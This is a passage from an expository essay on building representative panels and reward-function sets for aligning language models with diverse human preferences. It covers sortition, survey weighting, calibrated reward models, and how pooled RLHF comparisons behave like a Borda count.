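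A developer could instead settle for a weaker pairwise requirement, but weakening it can make it meaningless. If twice as many voters as before are needed to claim each ranking, a panel split equally between any ranking and its reverse always passes, even if the developer has never looked at the voters' preferences.

### Why real voters' rankings may not be enough

Limiting the panel to rankings that voters actually hold can make all three requirements unattainable. Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove this with four voters, six options and a panel of two. With the options relabelled, the rankings are:

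| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F |
| 2 | A B D C F E |
| 3 | B A C D F E |
| 4 | B A D C E F |

All four voters put A and B in the first two places, C and D in the next two, and E and F in the last two. They disagree only about the order within each pair, and each pair splits them two against two. To be proportional, a panel of two rankings must include both sides of each split, so its rankings must differ on all three pairs. But any two of these voters agree on exactly one pair. For example, voters 1 and 2 both put A above B, so a panel of those two has no ranking that puts B first, as the other two voters do.

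A panel made up of voter 1's ranking and its opposite on every pair, B A D C F E, satisfies all three requirements, even though no voter holds the second ranking. The voters' preferences in this example are single-peaked, so single-peaked preferences don't guarantee that a panel of real voters can satisfy the requirements.

This is a stronger argument for constructed profiles than the caution scores gave. With the caution scores, limiting the third seat to real people meant choosing 95 or 105 instead of 100, which still left a panel in the core. Here, every panel of real voters misses a view that half the population holds. However, the constructed profile may combine opinions in a way that makes no sense to anybody. If the three pairs concern related questions, incoherence could be why no voter holds that combination.

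### Calibrated sets of reward functions

A developer training models needs reward functions, but annotators usually supply only a few comparisons each, not a full ranking. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues therefore try to match the population's split on each comparison. For a prompt and two answers, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer, and let q be the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher. A set of reward functions is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if the average of (q − p)² over prompts and pairs of answers from the original model is at most ε.

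For example, two-thirds of the 12 people prefer a blunt answer to a heavily hedged one. Three equally weighted reward functions based on the panel 0, 1 and 100 match this split exactly. If they are based on the k-means panel of 0.5, 95 and 105 instead, only one of the three scores the blunt answer higher. That gives a share of 1/3 instead of 2/3, so the squared error is 1/9, or about 0.11. Weighting the profiles by cluster size removes this error.

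The proof that about 1/ε reward functions are enough works like an opinion poll. If we pick k annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight, we can use the share of the sample that prefers the first answer in a comparison to estimate p, the share of the whole population that prefers it. The expected squared error of this estimate is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k), so the average over all comparisons has the same limit. At least one sample must do as well as the average sample, so some set of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, always has a mean squared error of at most ε.

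An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points and needs at most 25 functions. Halving the gap to 5 points requires an ε of 0.0025 and up to 100 functions. Because ε is an average, a set can meet the target and still be badly wrong on a topic that rarely comes up.

The proof uses the reward functions of real annotators, so it doesn't show that constructed ones are better. Developers construct reward functions because they never observe anyone's complete reward function.

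Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even when there is only one prompt and the developer knows exactly how the population splits on every pair of its m possible answers. In this case, a perfectly calibrated set with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions exists (46 for ten answers), but Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find one unless P = NP.

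This is difficult because the splits on different pairs constrain one another. With three answers, every ranking agrees with one or two of the preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the shares of people who hold each preference must add up to between 1 and 2. With many answers, the constraints are far more complicated. An efficient way of finding perfect sets could also be used to check whether any population could produce a given table of splits. We could then efficiently solve the famously hard problem of finding the order of items that violates the fewest demands of the form "X before Y".

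### Training the set one function at a time

In practice, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues use an approximation. They train the first reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, whereas developers usually keep only the majority's preference. They then calculate the remaining error on every comparison and train the next model to correct it. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer the first answer and the current set gives that answer all the weight, the error is −0.3, so training pushes the next model towards the second answer. After adding each model, they recalculate all the weights to minimise the total error.

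They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model. The datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 annotators per comparison, although in one, PersonalLLM, the "annotators" were reward models. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve if only the order of its scores counts. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

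That last condition makes the benchmark easier to beat. Under it, a single reward function does best on a 70–30 split by siding with the majority, which gives a squared error of 0.09. A Bradley–Terry reward function also assigns a probability to each choice, so it could match the split by scoring the majority's answer about 0.85 higher. But it would still train only one model, with one way of answering, whereas a set is meant to give the minority a model of its own.

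The reward models in each set also had to differ from one another. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues had every model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed substantially, though least for the dataset of Reddit summaries. The top-ranked answers were less diverse than this might suggest. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five models shown in the paper ranked a cautious, neutral answer first, and those answers differed mainly in tone and emphasis. Reward models can only rank the answers that the underlying model generates, so if that model hedges on every controversial question, different reward functions will mostly favor different styles of hedging.

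They also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This would help remove functions that fit noise. But a function that faithfully represents a small minority also disagrees with most people most of the time, so a developer can't use the disagreement score to distinguish the two.

### Why pooled comparisons can't reveal the groups

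If a developer has discarded annotators' identities, the remaining data don't justify treating each reward function in a calibrated set as the views of a real group. The data include only the share of people who preferred each answer in each comparison, and infinitely many different populations can produce the same shares.

Two populations with different rankings can produce the same pooled comparisons, however many the developer collects. In one population, half the people rank a blunt answer first, a lightly hedged answer second and a heavily hedged answer third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In the other population, half rank the lightly hedged answer first, the blunt one second and the heavily hedged one third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Both populations therefore split 50–50 on every pair of answers.

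The difference matters when the system has to choose among all three answers. The lightly hedged answer is nobody's favourite in the first population, but in the second it is the favourite of half the people and the last choice of the other half. A developer serving the first population could end up with reward functions that describe the second, and they would still be perfectly calibrated. A system that picked one of these reward functions at random for each request would give the lightly hedged answer half the time and never give the blunt one, which half the users want most.

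Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept this limit. They aim for any set that matches the observed splits and do not try to recover hidden groups. They suggest asking annotators for rankings, or for the best of several answers, if a developer needs to know more than how people split on pairs.

Keeping annotators' identities would also help, since two comparisons from each person would be enough to tell these two populations apart.

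## Random selection, quotas and survey weights

Random selection doesn't require a measure of how well a profile suits each person, unlike clustering, committee rules and written statements. If a developer draws k panel members at random from n people, everyone has the same k/n chance of a seat, and every opinion gets its proportionate share of seats on average, including opinions that nobody thought to measure.

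### Random and stratified selection

A single draw of a small panel can be far from the average. Of the 220 ways to draw three of the 12 people, 56 (25%) include no cautious person, and 52 (24%) give the cautious third of the population a majority. Larger panels are more reliable. If a group makes up a third of a large population, its share of the seats is typically off by 9 percentage points with 30 seats and 4 points with 145.

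*Stratified selection* removes some of this luck. The developer divides the population into groups, called strata, and holds a separate draw in each. If the eight blunt people get two seats and the four cautious people get one, everyone still has a one-in-four chance of being chosen, but every panel has exactly one cautious member. The developer has to know everyone's group beforehand, which is realistic for age or region but rarely for caution.

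The number of strata also grows quickly as attributes are added. Kalaycı and Micha (2026) point out in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* that six attributes with three values each produce over 700 groups, far more than a typical panel has seats.

### Weighting the people who answered

Neither kind of draw works as intended if many of the selected people decline to take part, because those who agree often differ from those who don't. *Post-stratification* corrects the balance afterwards by giving each respondent a survey weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

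Suppose half the population are graduates, but 80 of 100 respondents are. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each non-graduate a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each group counts as 50 people. If 30% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates want a cautious AI system, the true share is 45%, but the unweighted survey gives 36% on average. Weighting removes this error as long as the respondents in each group resemble the rest of their group.

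Weighting also adds noise, because half of the estimate now depends on only 20 people. A formula due to the statistician Leslie Kish expresses the cost as an *effective sample size*:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64

The weighted average of these 100 answers is about as noisy as the plain average of 64. This follows from the variance of a weighted average, assuming that answers vary equally in both groups. Weighting is worthwhile in this example because it removes an error of 9 percentage points and raises the typical random error only from about 5 points to about 6. If graduates and non-graduates differed by less than about 12 points, though, the added noise would outweigh the correction.

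Survey weights change how much each respondent counts, but they can't restore a view that nobody in the sample holds. If 5% of non-graduates hold some view, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen non-graduates holds it. In that case, the view's estimated share among non-graduates is zero whatever the weights.

The same can happen with the caution scores. Suppose both people at 105 ignore the survey and the other ten answer. A developer who somehow knows that a third of the population is cautious can double the weight of the two people at 95. The weighted average is then 32, close to the true 34, but the sample still contains nobody above 95.

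Weighting can even increase the error. Suppose that 60% of all non-graduates want caution but only 20% of the non-graduates who answer the survey do, perhaps because people who distrust AI avoid surveys about it. Weighting then moves the estimate from 28% to 25%, further from the true 45%, because it gives more influence to 20 non-graduates who are not typical of the group.

### Raking and multilevel regression

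Post-stratifying by several attributes at once requires the population total for every combination of them, and at least one respondent in each. *Raking* needs only the total for each attribute separately. Suppose the population is evenly split by education and also by age, with 45 as the dividing line. The 100 respondents form a two-by-two table, with 50 younger and 30 older graduates in one row and 10 younger and 10 older non-graduates in the other. Raking proceeds as follows:

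1. Multiply each row by whatever makes its total correct, which is 0.625 for graduates and 2.5 for non-graduates. The age columns now total 56.25 and 43.75.
2. Multiply each column by whatever makes its total correct, which is 50/56.25 for younger people and 50/43.75 for older people. The rows now total 49.2 and 50.8.
3. Repeat both steps until all the totals are correct.

| Group | Respondents | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final total | Weight per person |
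|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 45 | 50 | 31.25 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 0.56 |
| Graduates 45 and over | 30 | 18.75 | 21.4 | 21.8 | 0.73 |
| Non-graduates under 45 | 10 | 25 | 22.2 | 21.8 | 2.18 |
| Non-graduates 45 and over | 10 | 25 | 28.6 | 28.2 | 2.82 |

Adding age reduces the effective sample size only slightly here, from 64 to 63. But raking multiplies whole rows and columns, so it keeps the sample's association between age and education. If younger graduates make up 35% of the population, their share in the raked survey is 28%, even though the age and education totals are correct.

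*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) is meant for surveys with few respondents in each cell (combination of attributes). A regression predicts each cell's answer from its attributes, and the cell's estimate falls between this prediction and the average answer of its respondents. In the simplest version, the average from a cell with n respondents gets a weight of n/(n + σ²/τ²), where σ² is the variance of answers within a cell and τ² is the variance of cells' true averages around the regression's predictions.

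Suppose σ²/τ² is 12 and the regression predicts that 40% of a cell wants caution, but 75% of its respondents do. With four respondents, their average gets a weight of 4/16, and the estimate is 49%. With 48 respondents, the weight is 48/60 and the estimate is 68%. The last step is to average the cells' estimates, weighting each by the cell's population.

MRP uses the regression's prediction to fill in empty cells. This often improves estimates of the national average, but it also moves the estimated views of a small, unusual group towards those of people who resemble it only demographically. MRP estimates how many people hold an opinion but doesn't choose anyone to represent them. A developer could use the estimates to weight profiles chosen by another method.

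### Lotteries with quotas

Weights don't help if panel members must have equal votes or take part in a discussion. Organisers of citizens' assemblies therefore correct the balance when they pick the members. They usually have to choose from a pool of volunteers, in which highly educated people tend to be over-represented, so they set quotas for attributes such as education, age and region and draw a panel that meets all of them.

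Quotas make people's chances of selection unequal. If the pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates and each group gets ten of the 20 seats, a graduate has a one-in-eight chance and a non-graduate a one-in-two chance. The survey weights of 2.5 and 0.625 have the same four-to-one ratio. Unequal chances also give volunteers a reason to misstate their attributes.

When several quotas overlap, many different lotteries always produce panels that meet them all, but some give certain people almost no chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues addressed this in *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (2021) with a procedure called LEXIMIN. Among these lotteries, it chooses the one that makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The organisers of the German citizens' assembly on nutrition used the researchers' sampling method.

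Suppose seven people volunteer for two seats: three younger graduates, two older non-graduates, one older graduate and one younger non-graduate. The quotas require one graduate and one non-graduate, and one younger and one older person. Six valid panels pair a younger graduate with an older non-graduate, and the seventh pairs the older graduate with the younger non-graduate. If the organisers pick one of the seven panels at random, the two people on the seventh panel each have about a 14% chance of a seat. LEXIMIN picks their panel 25% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time, so the younger graduates also have a 25% chance each, and the older non-graduates have 37.5%. No lottery that meets these quotas can give everyone more than 25%.

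*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) relies on two properties of this procedure. The procedure protects people in scarce categories from near-zero chances of selection, and it gives any two people with the same quota attributes the same chance. Neither property concerns attributes without a quota, and in the experiment on climate concern, demographic quotas did little to balance an attribute they left out.

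### FairGreedyCapture

Quotas for single attributes can also miss combinations of them. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, give the example of high-income Black women, who might get no seats on a panel with the right numbers of women, Black people and high earners. Their algorithm, FairGreedyCapture, uses a distance formula to protect every sufficiently large group of similar people, while keeping the equal chances of a simple lottery:

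1. Give every person a selection probability of k/n to distribute, and grow a ball around each person at the same speed.
2. When the people in a ball have at least 1 in undistributed probability between them, create a seat for that ball and assign exactly 1 of their probability to it.
3. Continue until nobody has any probability left. There are then exactly k seats.
4. Draw one member for each seat, using a lottery that gives each person the chances assigned in step 2 and never gives anyone two seats.

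For the 12 people and three seats, everyone starts with a 1/4 chance of selection. The four people at 0 fill one ball immediately, as do the four at 1. At radius 10, a ball around someone at 95 or 105 contains all four cautious people and creates the third seat. Every panel therefore has one person at 0, one at 1, and one at either 95 or 105. A simple random draw also gives each person a 1/4 chance, but it produces one of these panels only 29% of the time.

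Step 4 is harder if n/k isn't a whole number, because a person's probability of selection may be split between seats. Ebadian and Micha extend the table of seats and people to a square in which every row and column adds up to 1. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that any such table is a weighted average of tables containing only zeros and ones. Each of those tables describes one panel, and its weight is that panel's probability.

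Every panel the algorithm can produce is within a factor of 6 of the core. Ebadian and Micha measure each person's distance to their q-th closest panel member, since someone may want more than one similar person on the panel. For any q, with the seats its size entitles it to, no group can reduce this distance by more than a factor of 6 for all its members.

To see why, suppose a group could do so. Some part of it, with at least q × n/k people, must share enough representatives on the rival panel to lie close together. If c is the rival panel's distance for the worst-served person in that part, everyone in the part is within 2c of that person. Together these people started with a probability of at least q, so at least q balls of radius 2c or less must have taken some of that probability. Each ball contains both someone from the part and a member of the actual panel, and these two are at most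 4c apart. The worst-served person therefore has at least q panel members within 2c + 4c = 6c, which contradicts the supposed improvement.

If people care only about their closest representative, the factor is about 3.56. Greedy Capture has a lower factor, 2.414, but does not give everyone an equal chance of being selected. No equal-chance lottery can guarantee a factor below 2.

Uniform selection, the simple random draw, has no such limit for individual panels unless q equals the panel size, because it can draw a panel that leaves out a large group of identical people. It does better on average, since for any rival panel, the expected number of people whose distance would fall by more than a factor of 4 is smaller than the number needed to claim that panel's seats.

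Ebadian and Micha compared uniform selection with FairGreedyCapture for 40 seats on two datasets, giving the attributes random weights in each of 100 runs. The first dataset was a 1994 US census survey with five attributes, in which 8.3% of the population had the same profile. Uniform selection violated the core by an infinite factor in 84% of runs for q = 1, 9% for q = 2 and 36% for q = 3. With q = 3, a group qualifies if it makes up at least 7.5% of the population, as the 8.3% group does, and 40 random draws include fewer than three of that group's members about a third of the time. The rate for q = 1 is probably so high because any group of people with the same profile then qualifies if it makes up at least 2.5% of the population, so there are more groups that a random draw can miss. FairGreedyCapture's violations stayed below a factor of 1.6 for every q.

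The other dataset was a British survey with 250 attributes, in which no profile covered more than 0.2% of the population. Uniform selection never failed as badly on it. It did worse than FairGreedyCapture for small q and about as well for large q, so a simple lottery may be adequate for a population without tight clusters. Both tests based distances mostly on demographic attributes, and the method for detecting violations can understate them.

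FairGreedyCapture doesn't guarantee balance on any single attribute, and even an all-male panel can be in the core. Ebadian and Micha suggest adding each ball as a quota category, so that organisers can require a member from each ball alongside the ordinary quotas. LEXIMIN can then draw the panel from a skewed pool of volunteers, if the organisers know the population well enough to construct the balls.

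Groups too small to merit a seat on every panel can take turns across successive panels. Suppose a population has one group with half the people, one with a quarter and two with an eighth each. Kalaycı and Micha would give the last seat on a four-person panel to one of the smallest groups and the last seat on the next panel to the other. Their algorithms also give everyone the same overall chance of selection. The algorithms' approximation factor grows exponentially with the number of panels if both each panel and the combined membership of all panels so far must be proportional, but it stays constant if only the combined membership must be.

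### Whether a random panel decides as the population would

In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) evaluate panels by their decisions. They model people and policy options as points in the same space, and assume a panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance to its members. The *distortion* is that option's total distance to the whole population, divided by the smallest such total for any option.

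Suppose the 12 people must choose between a blunt answer at caution level 0 and a cautious one at level 100. Their total distance is 404 from the blunt answer and 816 from the cautious one. Every FairGreedyCapture panel chooses the blunt answer. A random panel chooses the cautious one whenever cautious people hold two or three seats, which happens 24% of the time, so the expected distortion of uniform selection is about 1.24.

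This difference nearly disappears with enough seats. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the number of random members needed for an expected distortion of 1 + ε is at most proportional to ln(m/ε)/ε², where m is the number of options. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the population and grows only slowly with the number of options. For ε = 0.1, their proof uses about 10,000 people for two options and 12,800 for 20. These figures are very conservative. In their tests on survey data, uniform selection had a distortion close to 1 with panels of at most 40 people, and FairGreedyCapture did consistently better.

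Giving everyone an equal chance of selection doesn't guarantee a representative panel. For example, a lottery could choose between two panels, each made up of everyone in one half of a divided population. Each person would have a 50% chance of selection, but both panels would be as unrepresentative as possible, and the distortion can approach 2 however large the population.

### DemPO: a panel drawn from preference data

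Sana and colleagues applied quota sortition to language model training in a method called DemPO. They started with the 1,394 people in PRISM who had supplied usable comparisons of AI answers, 57,750 comparisons in total. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, using targets for US adults and requiring the panel to be within 10% of each target. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members. They computed the LEXIMIN lottery, drew one panel from it and trained a model only on that panel's 5,737 comparisons.

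A second version kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of being on the panel. For comparison, Sana and colleagues trained one model on all the data without weights and another on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the US. All the models started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training and received 3,538 training updates.

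The models were tested on the 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 Americans helped write through Polis. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause. It then ranked the models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times, with the answers in a different random order each time. The table shows how many of the four rival models each model beat on average. The number of passes is calculated from the number of updates, which was enough to go through the full dataset twice.

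| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The panel-trained model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted model beat the unweighted model in 52.0%. The panel-trained model also beat the one trained on the US-representative subset 57.6% of the time. The ranking was the same for smaller models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

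Sana and colleagues conclude that representative training data brings a model closer to the public's values. But their own mathematics makes the size of the panel's lead puzzling. Let L_i measure how badly a model fits rater i's comparisons on average. Training on a panel of k people minimises the average of L_i over its members. If π_i is rater i's chance of being on the panel, the average of this objective over the whole lottery is

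(1/k) Σ π_i L_i

The weighted version minimises this. Its lead over the unweighted model was only about a sixth as large as the panel-trained model's. If the right mix of people were what mattered, the weighted model should have done about as well as the panel-trained one, or better, since it learned from ten times as many comparisons.

Chance is one possible explanation. The equality holds for the average over all panels, but Sana and colleagues drew only one, and its members may have given unusually useful ratings. Their confidence intervals reflect variation between questions and rankings, not between panels. Drawing more panels would show how much the result depends on who was chosen.

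Repetition could also matter, because the equality applies to the objective, not to the model that limited training produces. Every model received the same number of updates, so each comparison in the panel came up about 20 times, while each one in the full dataset came up twice. The models trained on the panel, the intermediate subset and the full dataset finished in that order, as they would if repetition helped. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel model for 2,200 updates, so that its parameters changed about as much as those of the models trained on everyone. It still came first, but it had still seen each comparison about 12 times. They didn't train a model on 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would have separated the effect of a small dataset from the effect of a balanced one.

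The weighted model's small lead is also hard to interpret. The unweighted version counted every comparison equally, while the weighted version gave every rater equal influence, however many comparisons they had supplied, and then applied the selection weights. Either change could have caused the improvement. GPT-5.2 also chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, so even a modest difference in length might account for part of the 52.0% win rate.

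GPT-5.2's five rankings agreed well with one another (average rank correlation 0.776), but this doesn't show that they match what people want, because no members of the public judged the answers. The constitution is also a weak test of how well a model serves minorities, because Huang and colleagues kept the statements that both of their opinion groups supported.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, 27 were in the UK, and most of the rest were in other countries. The quotas gave the panel roughly the demographic mix of US adults but didn't include nationality, because restricting the pool to Americans would have left too few raters to fill the quotas. If the test measured closeness to American values, it would be odd for this panel to beat a subset chosen to represent the US. More likely, the judge favoured qualities that people in many countries want, or good answers in general.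 The experiment shows that selecting raters can noticeably change a model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that demographic balance caused the improvement.

### Weighting AI respondents to match survey totals

Survey weights adjust how much each real respondent counts. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to respondents simulated by a language model. The system needs only a survey's published totals, such as the share of people who chose each answer, not information about individuals.

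The system starts by writing about 300 short descriptions of imaginary people, varying attributes such as ideology, personality and age. A language model answers the survey questions as each person. The system measures how varied the answers to each question are, then writes more descriptions of the kinds that produced the most variety. It also writes some for questions on which nearly all the simulated people agree.

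A regression then selects and weights these AI respondents. Let r be the actual share of people who chose a particular answer, and let d_j be 1 if AI respondent j chose it and 0 otherwise. The regression finds weights w_j that minimise

Σ (r − Σ_j w_j d_j)² + α Σ_j |w_j|

where the first sum covers every answer to every question used for fitting. The weights must add up to approximately 1. The second term penalises large weights, which reduces many of them to zero, and α determines how strong that penalty is. In one run on a survey about trust in science, 58 of 300 AI respondents kept a weight.

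Wang and colleagues tested the system on 14 US surveys by the Pew Research Center, holding back 15% of the questions in each. The mean squared error on those questions was 0.014, or a typical gap of about 12 percentage points between predicted and actual shares. With the same regression, the error was 0.025 when a model wrote the descriptions after seeing only the survey's topic, and 0.029 when the descriptions were based on census data. On the science survey, giving all the AI respondents equal weight raised the error from 0.009 to 0.033. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the weights.

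On the science survey, Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 descriptions, used k-means to group their text embeddings into 300 clusters and kept the description nearest each centroid. Compared with the original sets of 300, this made no clear difference for the topic-based descriptions and slightly increased the error for the census-based ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings grouped descriptions by wording and style, which doesn't necessarily match how the simulated people answer.

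An AI respondent with a large weight doesn't necessarily describe a common kind of person. When Wang and colleagues took AI respondents written for the US and refitted their weights to totals from Hong Kong, the overall error was lower than with respondents written for Hong Kong. But the Hong Kong set more often did better on the questions where the two populations differed most. Many sets of AI respondents can match the same totals, just as many populations can produce the same pooled comparisons.

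The weights can be negative. A negative weight can improve a prediction by cancelling part of another respondent's influence, but it can't represent a group's share of the population or a profile's share of the votes. To turn the result into a panel, the developer would have to require non-negative weights, which might reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues claim validity only for new questions within the same survey, and they warn against replacing people with these AI respondents in critical policy decisions.

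## When minority views disappear

The groups in most of the examples so far were large enough to claim a seat. Suppose instead that, of 100 people, 45 have a caution score of 0, 45 have a score of 2 and ten have a score of 20. The views of the ten can disappear when a developer recruits respondents, measures their values, fills the seats or turns the panel's preferences into answers. A loss at one stage is hard to repair later because each stage uses only the output of the previous one.

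### Recruitment and measurement

Suppose only five of the ten cautious people answer a survey, while all 90 others do. Cautious people then make up about 5% of respondents instead of 10%. Committee rules count respondents, so the panel would need 19 seats instead of ten to guarantee the group one. Survey weights could restore the group's share, but only if the developer knew from another source how common caution was.

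Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that preference data has often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. Even PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers.

People who do take part can express a view only if the questions allow it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had picked three of the four to express different values, such as traditional values, secular values and a balance of the two. Preferences varied widely within every country.

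When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, they almost always favoured secular values over traditional ones, and self-expression over survival values (economic and physical security). The range of values in their answers included only 41% of the participants' preference scores, so even views that aren't rare can go missing at this stage.

Most preference datasets ask people to choose between answers sampled from such models. Only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. When a set has no traditional answer, somebody who wants one has to pick something else, and no selection rule or weight can recover what they wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn these values even from PRISM. Asking one model for four answers that represent diverse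 values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%. It also worked better than sampling from all 21 models.

Software that summarises or predicts opinions can also misrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarise 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions, and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. A model trained to imitate human raters scored the summaries, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with real ratings. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models mispredict minority annotators even when they predict the majority well. This is a problem for any panel where a model predicts the members' votes, as in jury learning.

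Simulating respondents is especially likely to hide dissent within a group. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) finds that models consistently overestimate how common a subgroup's main opinion is. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real respondents to a US survey, but 60–69% among simulated ones. The share of variation among people with the same politics therefore falls from about 90% to 40% or less. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) says that studies in this field consistently find low variance and caricatured groups.

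### Which groups can claim a seat

Suppose all ten people at 20 are recruited and measured accurately, and the panel has two seats. K-means puts its centres at 1 and 20. The total squared distance is 90, because the 90 people at 0 and 2 are each one point from their centre. The best alternative, which groups the people at 2 with those at 20, totals about 2,650. The ten cautious people therefore get a profile that matches them exactly and, if seats count equally, half the influence.

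The panel 1 and 20 is in the core, but so is the panel 0 and 2, which leaves the ten people 18 points from the nearest profile. With two seats, a group needs 50 members to object, and only those ten are unhappy with 0 and 2. An objection to 1 and 20 would need people at both 0 and 2, and no profile is closer to both groups than the one at 1.

| Panel | Voice of the ten people at 20 | Average caution score |
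|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20, equal seats | 50% | 10.5 |
| 0 and 2, equal seats | 0% | 1 |
| 1 and 20, weighted by cluster size | 10% | 2.9 |

The population's average is 2.9, so only the weighted panel matches it. When Greedy Capture reaches radius 1, the ball around 1 contains 90 people, and the other ten are too few to fill another ball. The algorithm stops with the second seat empty, and the developer can give it to anyone.

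A group with a share s of the population has sn members, and the seat threshold is n/k, so the group can be sure of a seat only if k is at least 1/s. A 10% minority therefore needs the set to have at least ten seats in total, and a 1% minority needs it to have at least 100.

The group's members must also agree closely. With ten seats, every core panel has a profile at 20 if all ten people score 20. But suppose their scores are 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 38. The average is still 20, yet a panel with all ten seats at 0 and 2 is now in the core, even though the person at 38 is 36 points from the nearest profile. The person at 2 has an exact match and wouldn't gain from an objection, which leaves nine people, one fewer than an objection needs.

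Many real minorities are probably scattered like this. People who share a religion or a language may want quite different things from an AI system, and the more attributes a distance formula includes, the fewer people are close on all of them.

Rotating panels can reduce the size a group needs to be guaranteed a seat. Under Kalaycı and Micha's method, five panels of two seats have the same threshold as one panel of ten, so the ten people at 20 would get a seat on at least one of the five panels, though they might have none on the other four.

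Random selection doesn't require a group to be large or united, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a seat either. If a group has a share s of a large population, a random panel of k people misses it entirely with probability (1 − s)^k:

| Group's share of the population | 10 seats | 20 seats | 40 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

To have a 95% chance of including a group that makes up a share s of the population, the panel needs about 3/s seats, which is 29 for a 10% minority and 299 for a 1% minority. How often the developer draws a panel also matters. If a single ten-person panel supplies all the training data, a 10% minority has a 35% chance of having no influence on any answer. If the developer draws a new ten-person panel for every question, the same minority has no seat on about a third of the panels.

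### How pooled feedback settles the vote

A minority can have a seat, or thousands of ratings in the training data, and still have no effect on the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues give a short proof that standard training on pooled comparisons acts like a Borda count. Its core goes back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Fix a prompt, and let r(y) be the score of answer y. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as possible, every answer satisfies

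average over z of 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z

where z is a randomly drawn alternative. The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side is its actual win rate, or Borda score. If the two differed, changing r(y) slightly would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

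Suppose the 100 people compare answers at caution levels 0, 2 and 20, and prefer whichever is closest to their own score. The answer at 2 beats the answer at 0 by 55 to 45 and the answer at 20 by 90 to 10, so its average win rate is 72.5%. The answer at 0 averages 67.5%, and the answer at 20 averages 10%. A model that maximises the reward always answers at level 2, so the 45 people at 0 and the ten cautious people never get their favourite answer.

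With only two answers, a 51% majority can get its preferred answer almost every time. The reward gap between the answers is ln(51/49), or 0.04. If they start out equally likely, the majority's answer appears 55% of the time when β, the strength of optimisation, is 5, and 98% of the time when β is 100. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tested the reward-learning stage on its own in a controlled experiment and found that averaging preferences there systematically under-aligned minority groups. The preference data and the groups were artificial, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial systems.

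A Borda count doesn't always favour the majority, though. Suppose 60 people prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a hedged one. The developer then adds a clumsy paraphrase of the hedged answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The blunt answer still wins 60% of its comparisons. But the original hedged answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the blunt one and 100% with the paraphrase, an average of 70%, so it now gets the highest reward.

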